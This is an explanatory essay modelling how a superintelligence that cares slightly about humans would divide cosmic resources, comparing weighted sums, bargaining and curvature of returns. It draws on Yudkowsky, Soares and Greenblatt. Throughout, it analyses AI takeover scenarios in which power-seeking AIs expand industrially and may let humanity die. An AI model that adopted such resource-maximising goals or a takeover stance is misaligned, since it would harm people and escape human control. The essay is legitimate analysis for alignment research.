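# How a superintelligence would divide resources among its competing values: weighted sums and bargaining

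## The question: what a small concern for people would be worth

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that is far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Most discussion of such systems is about whether they would share human values. In an intermediate case, an AI cares somewhat about human welfare, cares much more about other things, and has enough power to decide how nearly all the matter and energy within reach is used. How much of it would go to people depends on the strength of the AI's concern for them and, less obviously, on the rule it uses to combine that concern with its other goals. Rules that could all be described as "weighing" one value against another can divide the same resources very differently.

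Such an AI is a partly aligned superintelligence, where "aligned" means that its goals match what people want from it. The human term is the part of its values that concerns human welfare, and the dominant term is all its other ends combined.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, and the reasons for expecting one to have mixed values are indirect. Developers train today's systems to predict huge quantities of human writing and then to do well on many kinds of task, which doesn't guarantee that a system will end up with a single goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that an AI might come to want useful strategies for their own sake, and so end up with one drive somewhat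 like curiosity and another somewhat like conservationism. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is more hopeful that an AI's motives would favour human survival. He guesses there is an 85 per cent chance that AIs which had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because other powerful parties, such as aliens, would compensate them for it. A reader who replied to him guessed that the chance of an AI caring as a result of its training was about 1 per cent.

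Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute the idea that an AI's concern for humans would be correct except for its low weight. They argue that getting some humanlike values into an AI is different from getting all of them in at a low weight. An AI that valued conservation might preserve people but edit them to suit itself. The example below sets this objection aside and assumes the favourable case, in which the human term is about human welfare as people themselves would understand it and only its weight is small.

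### Utility, resources and shares

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one plan yields a utility of 0.90 for certain, while another yields 0.99 with probability 0.9 and zero otherwise. The risky plan has an expected utility of 0.891, so an expected utility maximizer picks the safe one. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that such agents tend to take an interest in controlling everything, since nearly any resource gives them some leverage over the outcomes they care about. The exceptions are agents that are easily satisfied or that care only about the near future.

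"Resources" here means matter, energy and whatever an AI can make from them. Money is a poor measure at this scale. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's position under a superintelligence, the only long-run constraints are the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe.

Now take one fixed stock of resources, which the AI has to divide. The human term gets a share *h*, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the dominant term gets the rest, 1 − *h*. The human term has a weight of 0.01 and the dominant term a weight of 0.99. If the AI adds its values up, the utility of a division is

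U(*h*) = 0.01 × H(*h*) + 0.99 × D(1 − *h*)

where H measures how well things go for people when they have the share *h*, and D measures how well the dominant ends do with the remainder. Both run from 0 (no resources) to 1 (the entire stock).

If the AI picks the division with the highest total value, and each further unit of resources adds as much value as the last, the human term gets 0 per cent of the resources. If the AI picks the division that two negotiators would agree on, one for each value, and the human term's negotiator has bargaining power of 0.01 against the other's 0.99, the human term gets 1 per cent.

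### Having a value and acting on it

An AI that puts a weight of 0.01 on human welfare may still give people no resources. It does care about them, and between two worlds that are otherwise the same, it picks the one where people do better. But resources given to people usually can't also be used for something else, and the AI may always prefer to use them for something it values more. Similarly, a sprinter who mildly enjoys chess but has only one free hour a day may spend that hour on the track every day.

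In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault does not give people $77 just because they ask. A reply posted under *But why would the AI kill us?* uses similar arithmetic to argue the opposite. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most human societies would spend much more than that on minor goals such as preserving the environment.

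Both observations seem right, and they are compatible, since rich agents fund some of their small wants and never get round to others. A society is also made up of many people with separate budgets, so a minor goal needs only one enthusiast with $100 to spare. It is much less clear whether a single mind would work the same way.

A small motive can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Greenblatt lists several: the AI may be so impatient that even a month's delay matters a lot to it, it may be racing against other AIs, or it may never get around to acting on the motive. He notes that human organizations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that take few resources and have nothing to do with their main work, though an AI in charge of a huge industrial expansion might be better placed. He puts about 20 per cent on small motives being insufficient, which leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance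 that they exist and suffice. His list does not include an AI that maximizes a sum in which the human term is always outweighed, so the 20 per cent is too low if a superintelligence would choose that way.

### Four meanings of "cares 1 per cent"

Someone who claims that an AI "cares 1 per cent about humans" might have any of four quantities in mind.

One is the coefficient in a weighted sum, the 0.01 in the formula above. It sets the rate at which the AI would trade human welfare against its other goals, but it does not by itself determine what share of resources would go to people.

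The size of the concern for people could also mean its power in a negotiation. It might hold one seat out of a hundred in an imagined assembly. Or, in the bargaining theory that John Nash founded, its power might be the exponent on its gain in a product that the parties jointly maximize. A weak party can usually get something because the others want its agreement, but maximizing a sum doesn't require agreement from any of its terms.

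The 1 per cent could also be a frequency, meaning that the concern is active in one situation out of a hundred. Shard theory, an account of learned motivation, treats values as influences that certain contexts switch on. People's share would then depend on which situations switch on the concern. They might get a great deal if those situations include the decision about what to do with distant galaxies, and nothing if the concern arises only in conversation with users. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly warn on If Anyone Builds It that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice, since many different motives could produce the same good record, and most of them would not lead it to hand over a respectable part of the future.

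Finally, the 1 per cent may be the share of resources that people receive, *h* = 0.01, as in the $100-a-year comparison. In this sense, a superintelligence that cares 1 per cent about people gives them 1 per cent of resources by definition, but the definition doesn't specify its motive for doing so.

An AI's behavior, the coefficient on human welfare in its values, and the share of the universe humans would get are easy to confuse. Even if an AI behaves considerately on most occasions, we need one argument to show that its values give human welfare at least a modest coefficient, and another to show that this coefficient would give humans a corresponding share of the universe.

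### The problem of units

The coefficient also means nothing until someone fixes the units of each value. Suppose an analyst scores human welfare from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1. To describe the same preferences, the coefficient must fall from 0.01 to 0.0001. If the analyst keeps it at 0.01, the formula describes a different AI. Raising human welfare from its minimum to its maximum now adds 1 to the total, while doing the same for the dominant term adds 0.99, so the value that was supposed to count for 1 per cent slightly outweighs the other.

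People who advise on public spending often face this problem. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, treats "swing weighting" as critical, meaning that a criterion's weight should reflect both its importance and how much the best and worst options differ on it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments on whether people give an attribute more weight when its outcomes cover a wider range, as the standard theory requires. The range made no difference when participants rated importance directly. When they compared swings or made explicit trade-offs, they did give more weight to wider ranges, but the increase was smaller than the theory requires. An offhand "1 per cent" is a direct rating of importance, so it probably doesn't reflect the range.

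The remedy is to state the trade-off that the weight implies. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. In the running example, with both values on a scale from 0 to 1, the weight of 0.01 means that the AI would let people go from having everything to having nothing if that improved the dominant term by more than about 1 per cent of its full range (0.01 ÷ 0.99).

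The reader who replied to Greenblatt gave an example with explicit units. This AI loses 1 unit of utility for every living person it kills, gains 10 for every star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 for every star it uses itself. The ratio of 10 to 1,000 is almost exactly that of the running example, and the AI gives people no stars beyond what they need to stay alive. But killing all 8 billion people would lower the AI's utility by 8 billion units, as much as it gains from using 8 million stars itself. The reader concludes that the AI would slow its expansion a little to spare them.

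That conclusion depends on how many stars there are. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomical paper, puts the number of stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass at around 2 × 10²¹. Eight million stars is about four parts in a quadrillion of that. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. But even a trillionth would be 2 billion stars, and this AI would let everyone die rather than give up that many.

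### What hangs on the difference

One per cent of those stars is 2 × 10¹⁹, as many as in a hundred million galaxies the size of the Milky Way, or about 2.5 billion for each person now alive. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and human industry uses only a small part of that. If Greenblatt is right about the resources needed to keep people alive, a 1 per cent share would be at least ten million times what is needed. If people got no share and nobody else supplied those resources, he expects that they would die, probably as a by-product of the AI's industrial expansion.

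A 1 per cent share for people would still leave 99 per cent of the resources to other ends. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, distinguish "surviving", the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century, from "flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. A 1 per cent share could secure survival but leave flourishing very low. How low depends on one's ethics. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* distinguishes "easygoing" views, on which a wide range of futures come close to the best one, from "fussy" views, on which few do. For a total utilitarian, who adds up happiness without limit, losing 99 per cent of the resources means losing roughly 99 per cent of the achievable value. For someone who thinks that value levels off once everyone alive has a superb life, the loss might matter very little.

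Yudkowsky and Soares call it a cosmic-scale tragedy for humanity to ruin all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe. A contributor to the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* warns against reading "a tiny fraction of the best feasible future" as "barren", since the present world with all its harm and pain removed might be only a tiny fraction as good as that future.

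## Weighted sums with linear returns: why the smaller value gets nothing

Suppose a partly aligned superintelligence adds its values up, and each further unit of resources does as much for either value as the last one did. Write *w* for the weight on the human term, *a* for the human welfare that one unit of resources produces, and *b* for what the same unit produces for the dominant term. If the whole stock counts as one unit, the AI chooses *h* to maximize

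U(*h*) = *w* × *a* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *b* × (1 − *h*)

As the AI moves resources to people, this total changes at the rate *wa* − (1 − *w*)*b*. This rate does not depend on *h*, so each additional unit given to people changes the total by the same amount. If the rate is negative, the best choice is to give people nothing, and if it is positive, the best choice is to give them everything. Economists call such an optimum a corner solution. A mixture can be optimal only if *wa* equals (1 − *w*)*b*, in which case every division is equally good.

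The weighted productivities of the two values are *wa* and (1 − *w*)*b*. With *w* = 0.01, the human term has the higher weighted productivity only if *a*/*b* is more than 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. In the running example *a* and *b* are both 1, so the ratio is 1, far below 99.

| Share for people (*h*) | From the human term | From the dominant term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.9802 |
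| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Giving people 1 per cent of the stock would add 0.0001 to the total and take away 0.0099.

The same calculation appears in economics with perfect substitutes, goods that a buyer is always willing to swap at a fixed rate. Oregon State University's textbook chapter *Consumer Choice* gives the example of someone who likes Coke and Pepsi equally. If Coke costs $1 and Pepsi costs $1.50, they buy only Coke. If Coke still cost $1, someone who liked Coke 99 times as much as Pepsi would buy Pepsi only if it cost about a cent or less.

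Most shoppers buy a mixture of things, and the chapter explains why with a diner choosing between pizza and salad. If another dollar of salad would add more satisfaction than the last dollar of pizza did, the diner moves a dollar from pizza to salad. Each extra bowl of salad adds less satisfaction, and each slice of pizza given up is a bigger loss, so the gap closes and the diner ends up with some of both. With linear returns the gap never closes, and the diner keeps moving dollars until the pizza is gone. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a low-weighted human value as coming to the fore once the AI's other values are saturated. That can happen if returns diminish, but not if they are linear, because values with linear returns never saturate.

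*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) finds the same all-or-nothing choice for a donor who is torn between two causes and maximizes a weighted sum.

### More than two values

With many values, the total is an average of their weighted productivities, in which each value counts in proportion to its share of the resources. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the AI does best by giving everything to the value with the highest weighted productivity, even if that value has only a small part of the total weight. If there are a hundred equally productive values, one with a weight of 0.02 and the others with about 0.0099 each, the AI gives everything to the first, although the others together have 98 per cent of the weight.

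So the result depends heavily on what the dominant term consists of. The running example treats it as a single end that the whole stock can serve at once. If it were instead 198 unrelated ends, each with a weight of 0.005 and each needing its own resources, the human term's weight of 0.01 would be twice that of any other end, and people would get everything.

For the sake of argument, If Anyone Builds It imagines an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of them for "free people getting what they want", that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on that preference. An AI that maximized a linear sum would instead spend everything on the preference with the highest weighted productivity. If it had a million preferences, each equally likely to be that one, people would have one chance in a million of getting everything and would otherwise get nothing, so their expected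 share would still be a millionth.

### Resources that suit people better

The derivation assumes that all resources are alike. If they come in different kinds, the AI can decide separately how to use each kind, because the total is a sum over all kinds. People then get any kind of resource that produces more than 99 times as much for the human term as for the dominant term, and the dominant term gets the rest.

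An inhabited Earth could be a resource of this sort. Suppose resources come in lots with as much matter and sunlight as Earth has, and an ordinary lot produces 1 unit of either value. Dismantling Earth would also produce 1 unit for the dominant term. But 8 billion people live on Earth, and an AI that destroyed them and their homes might be unable to bring them back, so suppose leaving the planet alone is worth 500 units of human welfare. Leaving it alone then adds 0.01 × 500 = 5 to the AI's total, while dismantling it adds 0.99, so people keep Earth but get nothing else. If leaving Earth alone were worth only 50 units, it would add 0.5, and the AI would dismantle the planet.

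Even in the good case, people's share of all resources is tiny. If all of the roughly 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars shone like the Sun, Earth's sunlight would be about 2 × 10⁻³¹ of the total. An AI that maximizes a linear sum could therefore spare everyone alive, and *h* would still be zero to thirty decimal places.

The figure of 500 depends on what the human term measures. If it measures the welfare of people who now exist, Earth is special because they live there. If it measures total human happiness, no matter whose, Earth may be a poor use of materials, since almost all of its mass is underground, where nobody lives. An AI could probably support far more happy people by taking the planet apart and building habitats from it. In that case Earth would have no special value, and its materials would go to the dominant term with everything else.

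Earth might also count for much more than an ordinary lot in the dominant term, because the AI would start spreading from there. Suppose that using Earth's materials early let the AI reach one extra Sun-like star before the expansion of the universe put it out of range. One such star gives out as much light as about 2.2 billion Earth-sized lots receive. The AI would then leave Earth alone only if doing so were worth about 220 billion units of human welfare, instead of 99.

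On the other hand, the AI could save people without saving the whole planet. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone's. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. If people's lives have a high value in the human term, this energy could easily pass the 99-to-1 test. The rest of the sunlight, the oceans and the forests would have to pass the test separately, and some of this might fail. The AI might then keep everyone alive somewhere much more cramped than Earth.

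### Arrangements that serve both values

In the cases so far, whatever people receive is lost to the AI's other goals, but sometimes a single arrangement can serve both. Suppose there are two ways to build solar collectors around the Sun, equally good for the dominant term, and only one of them leaves Earth in daylight. Any positive weight on human welfare, however small, is then enough to make the AI choose the one that does.

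The AI would also give up a little of the dominant term if the human term gained enough in return. An arrangement that achieved 99.99 per cent of the dominant term's maximum and 2 per cent of the human term's would score about 0.9901, slightly more than the 0.99 from ignoring people. If the loss were 1 per cent of the dominant term's maximum, the human term would have to reach more than 99 per cent of its own maximum to outweigh it.

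Exact ties are probably rare. Yudkowsky argues that if training gives an AI a utility function with a hundred odd pieces, at least one will probably be something the AI can always improve slightly by using a little more energy. A gap in the collectors reduces the energy they capture, so for such an AI the two designs are not quite tied. The AI would leave the gap only if daylight on Earth added enough to the human term to pass the 99-to-1 test.

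People might also do well if the AI's other goals happened to require them. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects this hope, using the example of an AI that wants the kind of truths people tend to express. Keeping people around to talk would not be the best way to get more of those truths. Even if it were, the people alive today would not be the ones who take the fewest resources to feed.

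This seems right for an AI with no concern for people, since requiring them to be happy would be an extra constraint on whatever else it was doing. But an AI that gives some weight to people's welfare can choose an arrangement that includes them even if it isn't the most efficient for its other ends. The loss in efficiency only has to be small enough that people's welfare, at its low weight, makes up for it.

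Knowledge is a more likely case of overlap. Nearly any goal benefits from better physics, and an AI that makes a discovery for one purpose can apply it to every other purpose with almost no extra resources. But knowledge would do little for people who had no resources to use it.

### Small errors near the threshold

With *w* = 0.01 and *b* = 1, people get nothing if *a* is 98 and everything if *a* is 100. Someone outside the AI would have to measure *a* to within 2 per cent to predict which. But the AI would lose only about 1 per cent of its total by choosing the wrong corner. When *a* is 98, giving people everything scores 0.98 and giving them nothing scores 0.99. When *a* is 100, the scores are 1.00 and 0.99.

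*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) uses "value fragility" for the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. Linear sums behave like this near the threshold, but elsewhere even large changes in the weights can leave the allocation unchanged. If *a* and *b* are equal, raising the weight on human welfare from 0.01 to 0.49 would still leave people with nothing, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 would give them everything.

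An AI that was unsure of these numbers would still give everything to one value. Suppose it thinks *a* is equally likely to be 10 or 150. The average is 80, which is below 99, so if the AI maximizes expected utility, it gives people nothing. If it could learn the true figure before dividing the stock, people would have an even chance of getting everything.

### The shape of the frontier

The same result can be shown geometrically with multi-objective optimization, a field of mathematics and engineering that deals with several goals at once. Each division of the stock is a point on a graph, with its score for human welfare, H, on the horizontal axis and its score for the dominant term, D, on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier is the set of points where neither value can gain without the other losing. With linear returns, it is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

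Outcomes with the same weighted total also lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. The total is highest where this line, as it slides outward, last touches the frontier. If the two lines have different slopes, that point is an end of the frontier. If they have the same slope, they touch along their whole length. So no choice of weights makes giving people 1 per cent the only optimal division. In the running example, that division is optimal only if the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and then giving people 60 per cent or the entire stock is just as good.

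This is consistent with a theorem in *A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019), which states that when the available options form a convex set and returns are constant or diminishing, every point on the frontier maximizes a weighted sum for some choice of weights. The theorem holds for a straight frontier, but the point need not be the only maximum.

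Diminishing returns make the frontier bulge outward, so the sliding line can touch it at a single point in the middle. The frontier might instead sag inward if each use of a star system needed a large amount of resources before it produced much benefit. A weighted sum would then never select a point in the middle. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) uses such a frontier, with objectives to be minimized. Converted into benefits, one of its compromises has an H of 0.5 and a D of 0.375. No available outcome is better for both values. But with equal weights the compromise scores 0.4375 and either end scores 0.5, and with unequal weights one of the ends scores even higher.

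For this reason, *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) calls weighted sums problematic when nobody knows the frontier's shape in advance. Engineers who want compromises can use other rules, such as Chebyshev scalarization, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes. This rule compares each outcome with an ideal point, where every value does as well as it could, and selects the outcome whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest.

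In the running example the ideal point has H = 1 and D = 1. The weighted shortfalls are 0.01 × (1 − *h*) for the human term and 0.99 × *h* for the dominant term. The rule minimizes the larger of the two, which happens when they are equal, at *h* = 0.01. People therefore get exactly 1 per cent, whereas maximizing the sum with the same weights gives them nothing. But an AI that already maximizes the sum has no reason to switch to this rule, because the sum would be lower.

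### Values with no weight at all

An AI with a weight of 0.01 on human welfare divides ordinary resources just as an AI with a weight of zero does. But only the first AI would, for people's sake, give them resources that suit them unusually well or choose arrangements that help them with little or no loss to its other values.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove two theorems about the case where some values get zero weight. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the robot's objective rises with every attribute it includes. Each attribute has a minimum level, and increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited capacity. The robot pursues its objective as far as it can.

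Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed capacity to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be final.

This result doesn't determine how badly the person fares, because the included attributes may have improved a great deal. The other theorem gives conditions for unlimited harm. For any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually drives the person's utility to that level or below if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

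Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their objective includes only the first two. As the system optimizes, the designers' overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Their utility eventually turns negative whichever two attributes the objective includes.

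The states are compact if utility and capacity use both add up across attributes, if each further unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed amount of capacity, and if the utility gained per unit of capacity falls towards zero as an attribute grows. When everything is linear, the last condition fails and the states are not compact. A robot could then keep reducing an omitted attribute forever while the person gained more from the included attributes than they lost from the omitted one. If the process ended, the omitted attribute would still go to its minimum.

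## Weighted sums with diminishing returns: when the smaller value gets something

An AI that adds its values up doesn't have to give everything to one of them. Suppose each term's value is the natural logarithm of its share, so that doubling a share adds the same amount of value whether the share is small or large. With the weights of the running example, the AI maximizes

U(*h*) = 0.01 × ln(*h*) + 0.99 × ln(1 − *h*)

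As people's share of resources, *h*, grows, the human part of this total rises at the rate 0.01/*h* and the other part falls at the rate 0.99/(1 − *h*). When people have almost nothing, the gain is far larger than the loss. The two rates are equal at *h* = 0.01, and beyond that the loss is larger, so the total is highest when people get 1 per cent. In general, a weight of *w* gives people a share of *w*, which is also what they would get from a negotiation in which *w* was their bargaining weight.

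Productivity no longer affects the best division either. If a unit of resources produces *a* units of welfare, the human part becomes 0.01 × ln(*ah*), which equals 0.01 × ln(*h*) plus a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change which division is best. With linear returns, the best division depended on whether *a*/*b* was more than 99.

Using the logarithm is a strong assumption because it falls without limit as a share approaches zero. This AI would therefore treat leaving people with nothing as infinitely bad, and no scale from 0 to 1 can represent its values. The weight of 0.01 now means that if both terms had equal resources, giving one more unit to the dominant term would add 99 times as much to the sum as giving it to the human term.

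### How much curvature

The logarithm belongs to a family of functions in which the value of one more unit, when a term already has *x* units, is proportional to 1/*x*^*g*. The number *g* measures curvature. Returns are linear at *g* = 0 and logarithmic at *g* = 1. If both terms have the same curvature, the AI does best when

*h*/(1 − *h*) = (*w*/(1 − *w*))^(1/*g*)

The table gives people's share for *w* = 0.01. Its last column splits the dominant term into the 198 separate ends from the earlier example, each with a weight of 0.005.

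| Curvature (*g*) | Doubling a term's resources divides the value of its next unit by | People's share, one dominant end | People's share, 198 dominant ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 10⁻¹⁸ per cent | 84 per cent |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.000001 per cent | 7.5 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.01 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 1 | 2 | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 2 | 4 | 9 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| 5 | 32 | 29 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

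With a single dominant end, more curvature is always better for people. At *g* = 0.1 they get about 20 of the 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars. At *g* = 5 they get more than a quarter of everything, although the AI's other end has 99 times the weight, because extra resources soon add little to that end. When the dominant term is split among 198 ends, more curvature is worse for people. The human term then has the highest single weight, so weak curvature favours it, and stronger curvature moves the AI towards giving all 199 ends the same budget. The number of ends in the dominant term matters at every value of *g* except 1.

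Productivity, too, is irrelevant only at *g* = 1. Suppose resources go from doing as much for people as for a single dominant end to doing a hundred times as much. At *g* = 0.5, people's share rises from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, because spending on them is now a better use of resources. At *g* = 2, their share falls from 9 per cent to 1 per cent, because they now need less.

### Diminishing returns that still end in a corner

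In this family, the first sliver of resources has unlimited marginal value, so people always get something. Other curves start with a finite slope, so a value with a low weight may get nothing. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research compares an AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. The shopper buys only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of his fruit budget on apples. Even if he likes some variety, he might buy his five favourite fruits and never his tenth favourite.

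*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have a curve of this kind, valuing wealth of *x* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*x*). Such an AI would prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe, so its developers could cheaply pay it not to rebel. If the human term and the dominant term both had this shape, with weights of 0.01 and 0.99, the first dollar for people would add 0.01 × 0.01 to the total, and the first for the dominant term would add 0.99 × 0.01. The dominant term would get about the first $460, after which its next dollar would add no more than the first dollar for people. The AI would then split every further dollar evenly. People would get nothing out of $400, 27 per cent of $1,000, and almost half of a trillion dollars.

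Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee people a share. The AI compares the value of the first unit of resources it would give people with the value of the last unit it would spend on its other ends, and the result can depend on how many resources it has.

### Unequal curvature

There is no particular reason for the human term and the dominant term to have the same curvature, and a difference between them matters more than anything discussed so far. Suppose resources are measured in stars, the human term is logarithmic, and the dominant term is linear. When people have *x* stars, giving them more adds value at a rate of 0.01/*x* per star, while resources given to the dominant term always add 0.99 per star. The AI gives people resources until 0.01/*x* falls to 0.99. They end up with *w*/(1 − *w*) stars, or about a hundredth of a star, no matter how many stars there are.

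If the curves are reversed, one more star for people always adds 0.01, and one more for the dominant term adds 0.99/*y* when it has *y* stars. The dominant term gets the first 99 stars, and people get the rest.

| Stars in the stock | People's share: human term logarithmic, dominant term linear | People's share: human term linear, dominant term logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 per cent | 0 |
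| 100 | 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.001 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 per cent | 99.99 per cent |

The weights are the same in both columns. In a large enough universe, nearly all the resources go to the term with less curvature, and the weights only affect how large the universe has to be before that happens.

The difference in curvature needn't be extreme. If the human term has *g* = 1 and the dominant term has *g* = 0.5, the amount people get grows with the square root of the stock. Out of 2 × 10²¹ stars, they would get about 450 million, a share of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹³.

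A tiny share may still be a lot of resources. One percent of the Sun's output is more than 20 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Which pairing is more likely depends partly on whose idea of human welfare the AI learns. Forethought, a research organization, classifies ethical views by whether achievable value has an upper limit and whether it grows linearly with resources, faster, or slower. Under total utilitarianism, value has no upper limit and grows linearly. Most people's wishes for themselves probably don't follow this pattern, since someone with a superb life would gain little from another galaxy's worth of resources. An AI that learned its concern for people from ordinary human opinion would therefore tend to value human welfare with steeply diminishing returns, and would give it only a small share of resources if the competing value were linear.

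### Ends with a finite price

Some ends can be fully met with a finite amount of resources. Suppose the human term is one of these, rising from 0 to 1 as people's share rises from zero to *c* and then staying at 1. If the dominant term is linear, satisfying people completely adds 0.01 to the total and subtracts 0.99 × *c*, so the AI does it if *c* is less than about 1 per cent of the stock. If *c* is a billionth of the stock, a weight of slightly more than a billionth is enough.

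This result seems to settle the matter in people's favour largely because of the choice of scale. The dominant term also runs from 0 to 1, and it reaches 1 when it has the entire stock. A weight of 0.01 therefore means that the AI would give up 1 per cent of the stock for people, however large the stock. Suppose instead that the AI assigned a fixed value to each star. In the earlier example with 1,000 units of utility per star, it would give up at most 8 million stars for everyone's lives. In a universe of 2 × 10²¹ stars, that is a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ on this scale.

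The dominant term might also reach its maximum with a limited amount of resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers AIs that want things their developers can easily provide, such as a high score from whatever grades their work. It compares these wants to human hunger. Evolution made hunger powerful, but it is now easy to satisfy and rarely stops anyone from being a good person. An AI whose dominant ends were all like this could satisfy them and give the rest of the universe to people, even if it cared about people only slightly.

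The essay also warns that an AI's wants might be 90 per cent modest, needing few resources, and 10 per cent ambitious. Once the modest wants were satisfied, the ambitious ones would determine what the AI did. The same happens in a weighted sum. Suppose a modest end has a weight of 0.90, an unrelated linear end has 0.09, and a linear human term has 0.01. Once the AI has satisfied the modest end, it gives everything else to the unrelated end, which has nine times the weight of the human term. People gain only if no other unsatisfied end outranks the human term.

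### What it would cost to spare humanity

Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the share of the Sun's output that falls on Earth. Other estimates are shares of everything the AI could eventually reach. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has guessed that killing people could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Most of that gain would come from industrializing faster. An AI that industrialized as fast as possible would wreck Earth's climate, and he thinks keeping the planet livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year.

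In his 2025 notes, Greenblatt also treats delay as the main way that keeping humans alive would reduce an AI's eventual resources. An AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters for everyone, pause while it moved people in, and then continue. He thinks this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year, and would reduce the AI's eventual resources by well under a billionth. Galaxies move out of reach over billions of years as the universe expands, so a month is a very small part of the time available. Preserving Earth itself would take longer, probably less than a year, but he still expects the loss to be less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use about a trillionth. Once the expansion was under way, giving people a whole star would use a far smaller share than any of these.

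Whether an AI would give up resources for people depends on what it gains by doing so. If both terms are linear, it refuses even the smallest request unless people's lives are worth far more than what the resources could otherwise produce, as with the inhabited Earth in the previous section. If both terms are curved to the same degree, people's share is more than a billionth whenever *g* is above about 0.22, much less curvature than a logarithm has.

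Survival, however, is closer to all-or-nothing than to gradual. Suppose keeping humans alive adds a finite amount *V* to the human term and takes a billionth of the reachable stars, or 2 trillion of them. If the dominant term is linear and gains 1 for every star, the AI keeps humans alive only if *V* is more than 99 times 2 trillion. If the dominant term is logarithmic, losing a billionth of the stars lowers it by a billionth, however many stars there are. The AI then keeps humans alive if *V* is more than about 10⁻⁷. For comparison, doubling a logarithmic term's resources adds 0.69 to it.

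Greenblatt and the commenter with the peaches disagree about this. The commenter supposes that sparing Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion. That galaxy still contains a hundred billion suns, so the commenter thinks an AI would give it up only if it had some extra feature, such as strongly diminishing returns or a drive for variety. Greenblatt replies that he isn't assuming diminishing returns. He takes slight caring to mean being willing to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources on something, even after learning that one is extremely rich.

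His definition is consistent, but a weighted sum with a linear dominant term and a fixed value for human lives can't produce that behavior. With a logarithmic dominant term, the AI would be willing to give up the same small fraction of its resources however much it had. He also raises the possibility that the AI cares about more than how matter ends up. He notes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. An AI with a similar reluctance to kill could spare people whatever the shape of its other values, but that reluctance alone would give it no reason to share distant stars with them.

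Another commenter accepts that the AI might give each thing it values a fraction of its resources, but points out that it might care about a vast number of other things as much as it cares about people. With logarithmic returns and a trillion equally weighted goals, people would get a trillionth of the resources, which is at the bottom of Christiano's range and probably too little to keep them alive in their own bodies.

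### Linear ends at the scale of the universe

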